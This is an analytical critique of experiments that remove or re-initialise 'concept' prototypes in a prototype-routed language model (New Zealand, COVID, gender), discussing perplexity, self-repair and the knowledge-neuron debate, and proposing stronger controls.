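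These effects all have the expected sign and are larger than most of the effects for "women". They also fit the idea that a channel passes on what the text has already mentioned, because Abel Tasman and Waitangi are strong clues to New Zealand. The weaker effects are in two sentences about Quakers. One mentions Nelson, a city in New Zealand but also a common surname. The other mentions Aotearoa, the country's Māori name, which should be as strong a clue as Tasman but is probably rarer in the training text.

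Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the prototype is critical for storing and retrieving knowledge about New Zealand, but their test only measures whether the model completes the country's name after "New", where the usual competitor would be a word such as "York". It doesn't measure whether the model can still predict "Wellington" as the capital. A unit that helps complete place names in general would also pass this test. To rule that out, one could measure the probability of "York" after "New" and "Lanka" after "Sri". If only "Zealand" became less likely, the prototype would look much more like a hub for one country.

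The results for the "mental" prototype, number 9 in layer 6, are far weaker. Re-initialisation lowered the probability of "mental" by 0.62% in one sentence and by 0.17% in another. One of the baseline probabilities in this set is 1.35%, and a relative fall of 0.62% from there is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the sentence with the 0.62% fall, the perplexity of the whole sentence fell by 3.1%, so the prototype affected the other words more than it affected "mental". The fall in perplexity is also odd, because it means the model predicted the sentence better without the prototype. Yordanov and colleagues count these results as further support for their claim, but effects this small could easily come from an unrelated prototype.

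### COVID in three models

Yordanov and colleagues also trained two more models from different seeds and found a prototype for COVID-19 in each. They removed it and measured the probability of "COVID" in sentences about the pandemic. Depending on the model, 11 to 16 of the 21 test sentences gave usable results. One version of the results lists the changes as percentage points, but they must be relative, because in one sentence "COVID" starts at 1.5% and changes by −4.9, which would otherwise put its probability below zero.

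The table summarises the results for write masking.

| Model | COVID prototype | Sentences | Mean change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Layer 1, number 14 | 11 | +0.2% | −1.7% | +2.3% |
| Seed 124 | Layer 7, number 29 | 14 | −0.6% | −8.4% | +2.0% |
| Seed 325 | Layer 6, number 31 | 16 | −0.1% | −22.0% | +27.3% |

On average, masking the COVID prototype has practically no effect on the probability of "COVID" in any of the models. In the original model, masking barely changes it in any sentence. In the model from seed 325, the effects are large but go in both directions. Masking raises the probability from 2.4% to about 3.1% in a sentence about a shortage of ventilators, and lowers it from 2.9% to about 2.3% in one about rehabilitation programs. Re-initialising the same prototype raises it to 3.0% in the rehabilitation sentence, and by an average of 3%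 over all 16 sentences.

The largest fall in the model from seed 124 comes from a sentence that begins "covid - 19 lambda variant". Like the seed sentence about women, it reads like web page text and names COVID before the model has to predict it again. But removing the prototype has little effect on this sentence in the original model and raises "COVID" by 6.3% in the model from seed 325, so the explanation based on earlier mentions fits only one of the three models.

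Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that the effects vary. They attribute this partly to COVID having no natural opposite, whereas "male" and "female" allow a relative comparison. That explains why they could not calculate a gap between two prototypes, but removing a hub for COVID should still lower "COVID", which can be tested without an opposite. They put more weight on all three models having a prototype that responds most strongly to words about the pandemic. However, removing that prototype does not consistently have the effect expected of a COVID hub.

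The prototype's position may explain some of the difference. The original model's COVID prototype is in layer 1, and the ten layers after it give the model many chances to pick up the same information again. This helps preserve the model's predictions when the prototype is removed, but it also makes them harder to edit, because the prototype with the clearest theme may not be the right one to change.

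### What perplexity can show about side effects

Yordanov and colleagues describe their removals as highly selective because perplexity hardly changes. For example, write masking raises perplexity by 0.29% on the seed sentence about women. But they measured perplexity on the test sentences themselves, which shows how well the model predicts the other words in a sentence about women, not how the removal affects text on unrelated topics.

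Perplexity is also an insensitive measure here. If the probability of one token in a 30-token sentence falls by 16.6%, as it did for "women", the sentence's perplexity rises by only 0.6%. The probabilities of several other words could fall as much and the total change would still look small, especially if the model predicted some words better after the removal.

The unintended changes are not always small compared with the intended effect. In the model from seed 325, write masking lowers "COVID" by 1.8% in a sentence about herd immunity and raises the sentence's perplexity by 5.6%. A measure of selectivity should compare the change in log-odds for the target word with the changes for a fixed list of words from other subjects. If the "female" prototype is selective, the change for "women" should be several times as large as the typical change on the list.

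### Tests that change every prototype's routing

The test that forced a reworded sentence to use the original sentence's write and read weights acts on all the prototypes together. Yordanov and colleagues summarise its small effect as a ratio, which they call prototype-mediated robustness:

PMR = (JS before − JS after) / JS before

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A PMR of 1 would mean fixing the routing removed the whole difference, and a negative value means it made the difference larger. The mean PMR was between −0.093 and +0.013 for the seven kinds of rewording.

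The ratio gives every pair of sentences the same weight, including pairs whose predictions hardly differed at the start. If a pair's divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its PMR is −1, which cancels out a pair whose divergence fell to zero. This is why the mean PMR for changes in punctuation is about zero even though the average divergence fell by 19%. Average divergence is the better guide.

Two sentences with the same meaning should have similar routing anyway, so the small effect doesn't show that prototypes are unimportant. Forcing the routing of an unrelated sentence onto a text would be a stronger test. If the predictions barely changed even then, it would hardly matter which channel holds which concept.

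In another experiment, Yordanov and colleagues changed the meaning of the input by altering its gender, negation or grammatical number. Changing the gender shifted ProtoT's predictions by an average divergence of 0.037, compared with 0.004 for the LLaMA-style model. ProtoT's most likely next word stayed the same in 69% of these cases, compared with 89% for the LLaMA-style model. Yordanov and colleagues attribute ProtoT's larger shift to its prototype routing, but DeltaNet has no prototypes and its predictions shifted even more, by 0.054.

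Combining the two experiments would be more informative. Researchers could change "he" to "she" in a sentence, then restore only the "male" and "female" prototypes to their weights from the original sentence. If these prototypes carry gender, this should undo most of the change in the prediction, while restoring two other prototypes in the same layer should not.

### Removal in PRISM

The effect of removing a prototype is much easier to work out in PRISM, because removal subtracts exactly what the prototype's signature contributed to the token scores. Suppose a prototype adds 2 to the score of "love", which has a probability of 20%. If it adds nothing to other words' scores, removing it lowers the probability of "love" to about 3.3%. If the signature also favours "care", removal lowers that word's score too, and we can see this in the signature beforehand.

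ProtoT has no such list, because a channel's contents change with every text and pass through further layers. The results suggest that a ProtoT prototype might raise the score of "women" in one sentence and lower it in another, whereas a PRISM prototype always pushes a given word's score in the same direction.

The effect of removing a prototype still depends on how it is removed. Ley and colleagues hold the leftover constant when they remove or strengthen a prototype. If they recalculated the leftover afterwards, it would absorb everything the prototype had contributed, and the prediction would not change. If they removed a prototype before the model picked its closest matches, another prototype would take its place. The replacement would probably resemble the removed one and could restore part of the behaviour.

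Ley and colleagues report that suppressing selected prototypes can remove unwanted behaviours without further training and with no measurable loss in text quality. This is a more practical result than a change of half a percentage point in one word. It does not establish that each suppressed prototype stands for one concept, since a group can control a behaviour even if its members have other roles. An overall rating of text quality could also miss damage to a rare subject. Showing that removing a prototype affects only its own concept would require suppressing it alone and checking subjects that its signature does not favour.

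In PRISM, the effect of removing a prototype is also predictable for only one step. Once the model chooses a different word, it continues from a different text and its later states change. Removing a prototype doesn't remove the concept from earlier layers either, because prototypes act at the end of the model. The state that enters the output layer may still contain the concept "women", and the leftover can pass some of it to the prediction.

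### Knowledge neurons and self-repair

Researchers had a similar dispute about ordinary transformers. In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for the feed-forward neurons in BERT that contribute most to recalling a fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Doing the same to other neurons had little effect. These are relative changes, like those for ProtoT, but they are averages over many facts and go in the expected direction.

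In 2024, Niu and colleagues called the idea an oversimplification at best. They found that the same methods could also locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. The edits often changed the probability of an answer without changing which answer was most likely. Niu and colleagues accept that feed-forward weights store complex patterns, but they argue that these do not amount to knowledge.

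The objection also applies to the "New Zealand" prototype. Researchers can distinguish a store of facts from a pattern for completing a name only by testing the same knowledge in different ways.

Finding where a fact matters in a model may not help to edit it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that using causal tests to locate facts in particular layers was practically no help in predicting which layers were best to edit. The claim that ProtoT could allow targeted edits therefore needs separate evidence, such as an edit that changes what the model writes about one subject across many prompts.

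A small effect can also understate a unit's role, because later parts of the model may compensate for its removal. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often changed its output and made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in several families of models after removing single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between texts, and it sometimes overshot, leaving the model with more of the original effect than before.

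ProtoT could have the same tendency. Yordanov and colleagues train it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so leads it to develop backup routes, though McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect even without dropout. Self-repair could explain why removing the COVID prototype from layer 1 has so little effect, and overshooting could explain some of the rises.

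But if this explanation accounts for falls, rises and no change, no result could count against the claim, so the explanation needs a separate test. Researchers could remove the "female" channel while holding the outputs of all later parts of the model at their original values, which would measure the channel's direct effect on "women". They could then remove it again and let the later parts respond, which would measure the total effect. If the direct effect is a clear fall and the total effect is close to zero, the later parts compensated for the removal. If both effects are close to zero, the later parts had no direct effect to compensate for.

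A prototype with a perfect backup could still be a hub in the sense of collecting and passing on a concept, but changing it alone would not change the model's behavior.

### What would count against the claim

The most important missing control is to mask each of the 32 prototypes in layer 9 in turn, which would show how unusual the "female" one is. If all of them were equally likely to cause the largest average fall in "women", the "female" prototype would have only a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of coming first. Re-initialisation also needs several random draws for each prototype, since a single draw might happen to resemble something useful.

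There is also a gap in the evidence about unrelated concepts. Researchers could remove each of 20 prototypes in turn and measure the effect on texts about each of their 20 themes, which would give a table of 400 effects. If removing a prototype changes only its own concept, the table should show large falls where prototype and theme match and values close to zero elsewhere. The themes should come from labels fixed in advance, and each text should mention its theme before the word that the model has to predict.

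Removing prototypes in groups would show whether backups hide the effect of removing just one. Researchers could remove the "female" prototype together with the prototypes in other layers that respond most strongly to women, then compare the result with removing random groups of the same size. If removing this group has a clear effect but removing a random group or any single member does not, several units share the concept, and the label "concept hub" fits the group better than any one member.

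Tests with a mask that deletes exactly one channel would count against clean removal if either of two patterns held for most prototypes with clear labels. Removing a prototype might lower its own theme no more than removing a randomly chosen prototype with similar weights does, or it might lower other themes about as much as its own.
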